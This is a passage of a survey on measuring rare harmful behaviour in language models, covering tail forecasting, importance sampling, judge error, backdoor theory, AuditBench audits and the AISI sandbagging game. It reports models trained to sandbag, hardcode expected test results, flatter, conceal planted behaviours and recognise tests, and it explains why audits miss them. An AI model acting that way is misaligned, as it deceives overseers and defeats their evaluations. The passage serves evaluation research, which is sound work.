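The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 attempts per request. The models tested are small and not among the strongest now in use, so the percentages may not carry over to current models.

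The wording of a request can also change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing the meaning. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rephrasings.

Developers don't always report enough to tell these rates apart. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. A reader can work out the share of prompts that got at least one harmful answer, but not how often a single answer, which is what a user receives, was harmful.

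### From 900 prompts to 90,000

A prompt that draws out a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will look safe in an ordinary test, but it is still more dangerous than one that does so once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper written mostly at Anthropic, use such differences to predict failures that testers have not yet seen. The method has five steps:

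1. For each test prompt, measure the elicitation probability p, the probability that a random answer to that prompt shows the behaviour.
2. Look at the highest values, because much of the risk in use comes from the worst few prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in a thousand becomes −1.93, and one half becomes 0.37.
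4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to the point where S is 1/90,000, and convert that score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of 90,000 prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this scale.

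The line means that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose it is 20 for the worst prompt in 90 and 15 for the worst in 900, a factor of 0.75. It should then be 11.25 for the worst in 9,000 and about 8.4 for the worst in 90,000. The most dangerous prompt in a test of 900 would have about a one in three million chance of drawing out the behaviour, and the forecast for the most dangerous of 90,000 prompts in use would be about one in 4,600. If the 15 had been 14, the forecast would have been about one in 950, so a little luck in which prompts the test includes can change the forecast a lot.

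To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics, all asking for dangerous technical information. The total of 1.9 million prompts is 19 times Kaur's example of a feasible budget, though prompts that one model writes from one set of instructions are far from independent. They then used small samples of the prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among up to 90,000 of the others, for two Claude models and their versions from before safety training.

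Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually roughly right, but it occasionally misses by a factor of more than 1,000.

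For safety, forecasts that are too low are worse than forecasts that are too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The chance of a harmful answer also grows with the number of prompts. If 90,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 59%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

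The forecasts had smaller errors for misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In these tests, the model chose between two actions in a written scenario, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model) varied. The forecast of the worst-case probability was off by 0.05 on average. But a choice between two written options may be a poor predictor of what an agent does when it can act freely.

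Jones and colleagues could only simulate deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of prompts a day. The researchers also assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. A developer could come close to meeting this assumption by testing on records of past use, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working, and customers find new uses. Littlewood and Strigini make the same assumption in their calculations for flight software, but it is easier to defend for an aircraft than for a chatbot.

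### Forecasts that came out too low

Even when both sets come from one distribution, a small test can miss a whole kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none, but ten billion real ones would include about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, use this example to explain one of three sources of error in the forecast:

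- Chance variation in the top test scores. With a line through ten points, this tends to make forecasts too high. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from scale.
- Curvature. If the most dangerous prompts get worse faster than a straight line predicts, the forecast is too low, and if they get worse more slowly, it is too high.
- A rare kind of prompt that occurs in use and not in the test. This always makes the forecast too low.

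They tried the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, taking as the risk the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the risk for 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. The results probably differ from Anthropic's partly because real prompts are more varied than 100,000 prompts from a single set of instructions. A model trained to misbehave only on a secret trigger would be an extreme case, since even the top scores in an ordinary test would show no sign of the behavior.

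Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. When the mix of prompts and the way of scoring risk are fixed, the shape of the line's upper end is a property of the model, so further training can straighten it. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. The most effective attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained some. After training, the squared forecast error was about 60 times smaller on passwords the model had not seen in training, and the worst leak probability was also far lower. Training the model only to leak less improved the forecast by a factor of less than six.

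This is like rewriting a program to make it easier to test, and it has the same danger, which Bertolino and Strigini described. In an early version without safeguards, the forecast became much more accurate, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers prevented this by blocking any training signal that would raise a prompt's risk score. On the toxic prompts, where they also tried to change the model as little as possible, the gain was much smaller, a factor of 3.2. They tested only models of at most 8 billion parameters, on the same kinds of prompts used in training.

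Their result is compatible with Kaur's view that a harm rate isn't a property of the model. Testers can compare models if they use the same prompts and scoring for each, but if they change either, they may have to start the testing again.

### Fewer samples in exchange for assumptions

Direct sampling of rare behaviours requires many samples, even when testers have the right prompts. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around ten million. In 2026 several groups published methods that need far fewer, and each relies on an assumption about how the model fails.

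Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which means sampling from a distribution where the event is common and correcting for the difference. They make a less safe version of the model by steering it, that is, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that makes it refuse less often. They sample k answers from this version and estimate the real model's harm rate as

(1/k) × Σ [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x),

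where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the real and the steered model give answer x, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the steered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of them is 1,000 times less likely from the real model. In 500 samples, about 50 are harmful, each counts as a thousandth, and the estimate is one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the real model, the testers would most likely have seen nothing.

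The method matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and it works only if the steered model gives the same kinds of harmful answer as the real one. If the real model gives a kind of harmful answer that the steered model almost never gives, the estimate will usually omit it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to the prompts instead of the answers. "Five nines" means being right 99.999% of the time. They replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Mistakes clustered on a few versions. On one problem, 82% of one model's mistakes came on versions where a certain fraction was 2/7.

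Their method starts with random versions, and each later round samples more often the values that appeared in problems the model got wrong. After ten rounds, it estimates the overall failure rate with the same kind of correction as before. Testers need only the model's answers, so the method also works on a model whose weights are secret.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, but most were much smaller. The largest came from a test in which the model answered each problem 16 times and the majority answer counted. When the same model answered each problem only four times, the saving almost disappeared because more of the mistakes were random. The method also needs some failures to learn from, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem where failures were too rare to find. Harmful requests don't have such a clear list of blanks, so the savings on a safety benchmark could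 be different.

Another approach is to make a failure common, measure its rate and extrapolate back. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated how often a small Qwen model shows rare harmful behaviours by blending its token probabilities with those of a less safe variant. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) extended this idea in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They compare a model's token probabilities before and after further training that makes a failure rarer. They then shift the probabilities in the opposite direction to that training, past those of the original version, to make the failure frequent.

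Their main example is a model that has learned to compare secret codes in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. In 2,000 attempts, it typically makes no mistake. Let α measure the distance along the path, with −1 for the trained version and 0 for the original. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts, or 12%. The probabilities of those 124 failures also show how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. If this slope is s, the estimate at any other point β is

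0.12 × exp((β − 4.5) × s).

With a hypothetical slope of 1.7, the trained version would fail about once in 95,000 attempts, but with a slope 10% lower, it would fail about once in 37,000. An error in the slope matters more the further the testers extrapolate, and the line may not stay straight.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 extrapolation estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. One estimate was about eight times too low, and another was five times too high. They also used the same failures for an importance-sampling estimate, which was often more accurate on short pieces of code, where the failure always took the same form. On longer code, it was sometimes far off. In one task, none of the real model's failing programs appeared in the amplified sample, and importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate, while extrapolation gave 1.3 times that rate.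 Testers can't tell from the amplified sample alone whether a form of failure is missing.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. A probability of one in 100,000, for example, is the product of five successive probabilities of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the tenth of the samples that look closest to failure and generates more like them. With 20,000 samples per stage, the total is about 100,000 instead of ten million. The method measures closeness to failure as a distance in the model's internal activity, so it assumes that harmful and harmless cases occupy different regions there. On jailbreaks, its estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but those values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be considerably larger.

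| Method | Saving | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers from a steered model | 10–20 times | Weights | The steered model fails in the same ways |
| Learning which prompts cause failure | From almost none to 156 times | Answers only | Failures cluster on a few inputs |
| Amplifying and extrapolating | About 1,000 judged answers where direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands | Token probabilities of two versions | The logarithm of the failure rate changes steadily |
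| Chain of common events | About 100 times (calculated) | Internal activity | Failures look different inside a model |

Schwarzer and Niekum's training changes the model that customers use, but the other methods make it easier to evaluate without altering it. How much easier depends heavily on the model and the task. Testers can check the methods' assumptions only where failures are common enough to count directly, and nobody has such a count for a rate of one in a billion.

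### A stricter judge changes the rate

An answer counts as harmful only if the oracle labels it harmful, and for large samples the oracle is usually another model acting as judge. Angell and colleagues use a judge that scores the answer to each harmful request at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would give an equal or higher harm rate for the same answers.

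Kaur sees flagging borderline answers as a way around the limits of small benchmarks. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful answers to 1 prompt in 10,000, and answers that are at least borderline to 1 in 100. Shifting the odds tenfold takes about 46,000 prompts with no flagged answers if the judge flags only serious harm, and about 460 if it flags borderline answers too. But the smaller test measures borderline answers, so testers can draw a conclusion about serious harm only by assuming that models with fewer borderline answers also give fewer seriously harmful ones. That assumption may be reasonable for two versions of one model and less so for models from different companies.

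Oracles that need little computation can be wrong in more basic ways. Jones and colleagues based most of their forecasts on the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers. This misses answers that give the same information in a different word order. They also used the probability of a single telling keyword, which gives higher figures. Schwarzer and Niekum scored only the first token of each reply in the password experiment. When they later sampled longer replies from one of the untrained models, it leaked the password 388 times, and 170 of those leaks (44%) appeared only after the first token, so scoring that token alone would have missed them.

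Testers can correct for a judge's errors if they measure them. Wang and colleagues multiply the rate at which their method flags cases by

precision / recall,

where precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures and recall is the share of real failures that the method flags. If it flags one case in 10,000, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, the corrected rate is 1.6 in 10,000. They have to measure both figures again when the mix of users changes. They treat the share of hostile users as an explicit assumption, because the same model will break its rules more often if one user in 100 is hostile than if one in 1,000 is.

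Published rates are also hard to compare because judges differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, notes that the measured success of jailbreaks depends on the evaluator, the assumed attacker and the number of attempts. Organisations make different choices on all three.

False alarms become a serious problem when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in a million, and the judge catches 90 of them but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. It flags about 1,090 answers, so the measured rate is nearly 11 times the true one. People can read the flagged answers and discard the false alarms, but finding the ten harmful answers that the judge missed would mean reading the other 998,910, which isn't realistic.

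## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviour

A test that finds no harm is weak evidence against harm from a kind of input that is rare in testing but common in use. Some researchers have calculated how much any tester must miss in this situation. Others plant a known behaviour in a model, give the model to auditors with a limited budget, and count how often the auditors find the behaviour.

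### Rare in tests, common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves normally except on certain inputs, called triggers. Nobody has to design them. A self-driving car may meet snow rarely in testing and daily with an owner who lives in the mountains. A trigger could also be any sign that nobody is testing the model. The calculation uses four quantities:

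- ε is the share of test inputs that are triggers.
- δ is the share of inputs in real use that are triggers.
- L is how much more harm the model does on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of test inputs, which the tester draws at random from the test mix.

The tester wants to estimate the average harm in use. Take a safe model and an unsafe one that differs from it only on triggers. However the tester turns results into an estimate, for at least one of these two models the expected error is at least

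(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The chance that all m tests miss the triggers is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the tester has seen the same answers from both models and has to give the same estimate for both. But their true risks differ by at least δL, so the estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. If the two models are equally likely, the tester faces that one half the time, so the average error in this case is at least δL/4. This bound is loose, because even guessing the midpoint is off by at least δL/2 every time, and no other guess does better in the worst case.

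Suppose one test input in a million is a trigger and the tester runs 100,000 tests. The probability that the tester never meets a trigger is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 0.905. If triggers make up 1% of real use and always cause harm, the expected error in the tester's estimate of the harm rate is at least 0.23 percentage points. A tester who applied the rule of three to 100,000 clean tests would put the harm rate below 3 in 100,000, when it is 1 in 100. The tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of meeting at least one trigger.

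Testers can choose each input based on earlier answers, as red teams do when they follow up on odd ones, instead of drawing inputs at random. For such testers, Srivastava's bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which no longer contains δ. In the proof, the triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs so that a clever tester can't home in on them. This makes the triggers about as rare in use as in testing, and in the same example the bound is about 10,000 times smaller. So the statistical argument shows that even a clever tester can miss triggers, but only in a case where missing them does little harm.

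### Cryptography and access to the weights

Srivastava has to assume that trapdoor one-way functions exist to show that even a clever tester can miss a large danger. Such a function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Cryptographers rely on these functions but have not proved that they exist. In this construction, whoever runs the deployed system holds the key, and every input in use is a trigger, but a tester without the key has almost no chance of producing one. The result also requires that testers cannot run the function themselves, so it may not hold for testers who have the weights and can find the function in them.

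In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already proved something similar about dishonest suppliers. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can do this to any such model, and no tester with black-box access and a realistic amount of computing can find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one.

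For two training methods far simpler than those behind today's language models, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a tester with the weights and the training data still can't tell a model with planted hidden behaviour from one without it. They leave open whether this extends to other popular methods. They also suggest protections that don't depend on detection. A customer could demand proof that the supplier carried out the agreed training correctly, including its random choices, but this helps only if the supplier provides just the computing. The customer could also add random noise to every input, which helps only if they know roughly how large a change to the input triggers the hidden behaviour.

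In Srivastava's setting, a tester with the weights could use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect when the model has recognised a trigger. The difficulty of testing then depends on the probe's accuracy rather than on how rare triggers are in the test mix. Srivastava gives a formula for the number of samples this takes, but this method requires inputs from real use, and a tester who has those may not need a probe. If triggers make up 1% of use, 300 real inputs have a 95% chance of including at least one. A probe is more useful when nobody can easily judge the model's answers.

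The formula is also unreliable, because its correction for probe errors works only if the probe is perfect or flags exactly half of all inputs. If the probe is right 90% of the time and triggers make up 1% of inputs, the formula would give a figure of about 0.09 for the harm on triggers when the true figure is 1.

All these results concern worst cases, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models have such triggers. Experiments are needed to measure how much auditors miss in practice.

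### 56 models and one budget

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another, when given an impossible programming task, writes in the expected test results and presents this as a solution. The models rarely admit to their behaviour when asked.

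Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers planted it with either example conversations that show it or documents that describe it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to admit to it. This allows comparisons between models that do the same thing but learned it differently.

The auditor is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It may write up to 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, and must then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if another model judges any guess correct. The researchers ran each of 13 tool set-ups 16 times on every model, about 11,600 audits in all. The table gives some of the results.

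| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| One of three prompting tricks, used unaided | 34.5–35.0% |
| Opening words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

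The first prompting trick forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words, the second has it write the user's message instead of its own, and the third has it continue text outside any conversation. These tricks helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them. On its own, the agent did not use text continuation at all in two thirds of the audits where it was available.

The tricks can reveal a hidden behaviour even if the model never confesses to it. When the model that favours Anthropic's researchers had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of one version and in 14 of 16 audits of another.

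How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting their behaviour, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on average across tools. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%. The behaviours, auditor and budget were the same for both groups. On the second group, which was the hardest to audit, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

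Some models are much harder to audit than others, but which ones are harder can depend on the tool. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and the models that defer to mistaken users in 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, it identified the first group in 37 and the second in 41. This reversal is narrow and could be partly chance, but it matches the software view's prediction that two testers can disagree about which of two faults is harder to find.

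AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour to find, and an agent that makes ten guesses loses no credit if nine are wrong. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses, and the agent would make ten guesses about a harmless model too.

Even if somebody could check the guesses perfectly, an audit that found nothing would be only modest evidence that the model is harmless. With the best tool's 58% success rate, it would multiply the odds of harmlessness by 1/(1 − 0.58), or 2.4. With the 22.2% success rate for the hardest group, it would multiply them by 1.3. Repeating the audit helps only if the agent misses behaviours by chance, and it misses some almost every time. On one model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent with ordinary chat succeeded once in 16 attempts.

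### What white-box tools add

Sheshadri and colleagues found that white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. The tools made little difference on models that had learned their hidden behaviour from conversations and had the weaker training against admitting it. They lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on both groups with the stronger training.

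Extra information can make an audit worse because the agent has a fixed budget and follows false leads. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its tokens investigating them. The agent also failed to use good evidence. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activity down into features that people can label. In the model that cheats on programming tasks, the tool found features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

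These results depend partly on the particular tools used. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a better-built version of honesty steering. On the two groups of models trained on documents, an agent with this tool found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of audits, compared with 35% to 39% with the original steering tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The improvement came from the better tool alone, though these models are relatively easy to audit.

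In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. They trained it on about 600 other versions of the same Llama model with known planted behaviours. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this adapter, against 53% with the next best method in their comparison and 44% with the best white-box method. The lead may be smaller than this, because Sheshadri and colleagues have since corrected and retrained some of their models and now put the best black-box tool at 58%.

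An introspection adapter takes a lot of work to build but is then quick to apply to any number of versions of the same starting model. Testers would have to build another for a different starting model. The adapter also works less well on behaviours the starting model already had. In a test with two behaviours, the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers had planted them after building it, but in 8% and 10% when the starting model already had them. A developer who doesn't know when in training a behaviour arose is closer to the second case.

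### An audit with harmless models among the suspects

AISI ran a smaller experiment that did count false alarms, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, and it threatens any capability claim that rests on failed attempts. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of people had to say which were sandbagging. Two of the models were, each scoring at least ten percentage points below its actual ability on some task. The other three were harmless, though the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages halfway through their reasoning.

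The blue team first had 160 person-hours, with access to the models' outputs and internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model.

| Model | Truth | After 160 hours | After 80 more hours, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
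| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model out of five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. In the first phase, the team raised a false alarm about every harmless model and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. One of the harmless models, Yew, was a copy of a small model that the team already knew to be harmless, padded with layers that do nothing. The team had expected a more capable model and mistook Yew's errors for sandbagging. To win, the team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, which probably also made its probabilities more extreme.

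At $100 an hour, the 240 hours would cost $24,000, or $4,800 per model, not counting computing. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, a blue team took 40 hours to catch one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms about three harmless ones. The final game's team had six times as long but did worse because its models were harder to judge.

The first phase also shows why access to a model's internals may not be enough. The team's deception probes correctly gave high readings on Cedar across many tasks. But they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team had no firm baseline because it had no set of answers that it could be sure a suspect model had given honestly. It relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, which misled it.

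Training helped more. The team trained a model on a single correct worked answer to a test question and measured how much its score rose. Cedar's scores rose to at least its full ability. But a jump in score does not prove sandbagging, because Baobab also improved by ten points on hard science questions, and the small model the team knew to be harmless improved by ten points on a set of reasoning tasks.

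The team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking tasks, or train Yew at all. Taylor and colleagues later found that one worked example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 points, and they think the same method would have reduced the suspicion of Yew. A few more days might have brought the team to four out of five, though Baobab would probably still have been a false alarm. But the researchers already knew the answers when they ran these checks.

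To support a capability claim, testers need to know what a model can do, but they may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Training on one worked example brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this routinely. The example has to be of the right kind, since training on other tasks didn't improve Oak's hacking. Open-ended work such as research may have no correct worked answer to train on.

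Shenoy and colleagues later tried an introspection adapter on Cedar and Oak. It described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. The difference is a signal, but with only two sandbagging models it is hard to set a threshold for flagging a model. The original game was also small, with one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial. It shows that false alarms can be a serious problem but can't give a reliable rate for them.

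### Planted behaviours as mutants

AuditBench resembles mutation analysis, and the 58% for the best tool is in effect a mutation score for an auditor.

*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) gives two assumptions that justify treating such a score as evidence about real faults. The first is that programmers are competent, so real faults are mostly small slips in nearly correct code. This assumption has no obvious counterpart for language models, because nobody writes their weights. The second is that tests which catch planted faults also tend to catch real ones. The paper notes that nobody had systematically checked how well planted faults represent real ones in neural networks.

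Planted behaviours could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. Their best tool, which has the model continue raw text, succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The tool was probably detecting the documents in part, and a natural behaviour may not come from any such documents.

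There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The researchers trained these models not to admit to their behaviour, whereas an accidental bad habit would come without that training. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to do worse, so the models could underperform without reasoning about it. A model that chose when to underperform might have to reason about the choice, and a tester might be able to read that reasoning. But such a model might also resist the training that brought out Cedar's abilities so easily.

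Planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model, which changes how well auditing tools work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared model organisms, which are models made for such audits. Two of them showed the same harmless quirk about 71% of the time, but one could hold a normal conversation and the other kept repeating itself.

Wang and colleagues then looked at 19 small models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), whose makers had planted three quirks, each by up to seven methods. A simple white-box tool, the logit lens, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Tests on damaged models may therefore understate how well this tool would work on a real product. The researchers also reviewed 11 earlier studies, including AuditBench. All measured whether the planted behaviour was present,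 but none fully measured whether the model could still chat normally. The revised AuditBench paper does report some checks of this kind, in which three of its models kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

Sometimes a model shows its planted behaviour only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may have missed little. Mutation analysis has the same problem with equivalent mutants, which are planted changes that don't affect what a program does, so no test can catch them. AuditBench's main results use the larger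 Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Until someone shows that it does, success rates like AuditBench's are more useful for comparing tools on the same models than for estimating how much an audit of an ordinary model would miss. Even these comparisons need models trained in several ways, because the white-box tools helped on one group of models and hurt on another.

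Sheshadri and colleagues found one fault in their own models that they had not planted. Some of the models finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. A scan of 11,060 audit transcripts found this in 20.3%, almost all from models with the stronger training against admitting their planted behaviour. A mistake in the training data caused the fault. In the worst model, it appeared in 66.3% of responses to a set of test prompts. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the figure was 0.6%, all of them false alarms.

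This fault was frequent and obvious, unlike most of the planted behaviours. The audits had recorded it more than 2,000 times, but their scoring counted only guesses about the planted behaviour, so it was found only through a separate search for unplanned behaviour. The same search flagged other oddities, which reappeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 further samples. The researchers think these may have been flukes, but a real behaviour that a model shows once in 10,000 answers would look much the same.

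## Models that recognise a test

Auditors usually assume that a system responds the same way to the same input whether or not anyone is testing it. Ordinary software can break this assumption. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from readings such as speed, steering and air pressure. The cars kept their emissions controls fully on during a test and cut them back on the road, where some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

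Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. Others later extracted the software and found the conditions it checked, which were lines of code that a person could read to work out when the cars would behave differently.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A language model may learn during training to tell tests from real use, but its weights contain no readable lines of code that make this distinction. The recognition may appear explicitly in the model's reasoning or answer, or only in its internal activity.

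### Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its preliminary tests found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little more about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments". It expected these to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo says its tests are not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

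Kaur's likelihood ratio helps explain why repeating the same tests would not have been enough. Suppose one model never misbehaves, and another misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test. If the second model recognises every test, both models will pass them all, so even a thousand clean results have a likelihood ratio of 1. To tell the models apart, testers need situations that the second model does not recognise as tests, or a way to measure how much recognition changes its behaviour.

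AISI had less trouble with the same model. It spent three working days checking whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would try to sabotage AI safety research, and found no attempts. It also compared the model's evaluation awareness with that of two older Anthropic models.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of a pair of conversations (chance is 50%) | 62% | 72% | 80% |
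| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Unprompted mentions of being tested fell by about four fifths, but the models' ability to recognise a test when asked rose sharply. A tester who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that AISI's tests had become more convincing. The last row would be easier to interpret if the table also gave the share of real conversations that each model mistook for tests.

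Apollo and AISI both tested early versions of Opus 4.6. Apollo stopped testing because the model so often mentioned being tested, while AISI saw such mentions in 2.3% of interactions. How easily a model recognises a test therefore seems to depend on the test as well as the model.

### The price of a recognisable test

Let r be the share of test sessions that the model recognises, a the rate of harmful actions in those sessions, and b the rate in the others. A tester measures

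ra + (1 − r)b.

The tester usually wants to know b, since most real use does not look like a test. If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, a is 0, and only the unrecognised sessions provide any evidence. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that b is below a limit L then takes about

3 / (L(1 − r))

clean sessions. This is close to Srivastava's calculation for hidden triggers, with the sessions that pass for real use as the triggers. The table uses a limit of one in 1,000 and a price of $10 per session, AISI's average for a hacking attempt. Many other tests would cost less.

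| Share of sessions recognised | Clean sessions needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | $30,000 |
| 12.5% | 3,400 | $34,000 |
| 45.5% | 5,500 | $55,000 |
| 90% | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| 99% | 300,000 | $3 million |
| 100% | No number is enough | |

If the model recognises 99% of sessions as tests, a tester who could bring this down to 90% would save $2.7 million on runs, so it would be worth spending up to that amount on making the tests more realistic. The second and third rows use AISI's figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The same tests would need about 60% more sessions for the newer model.

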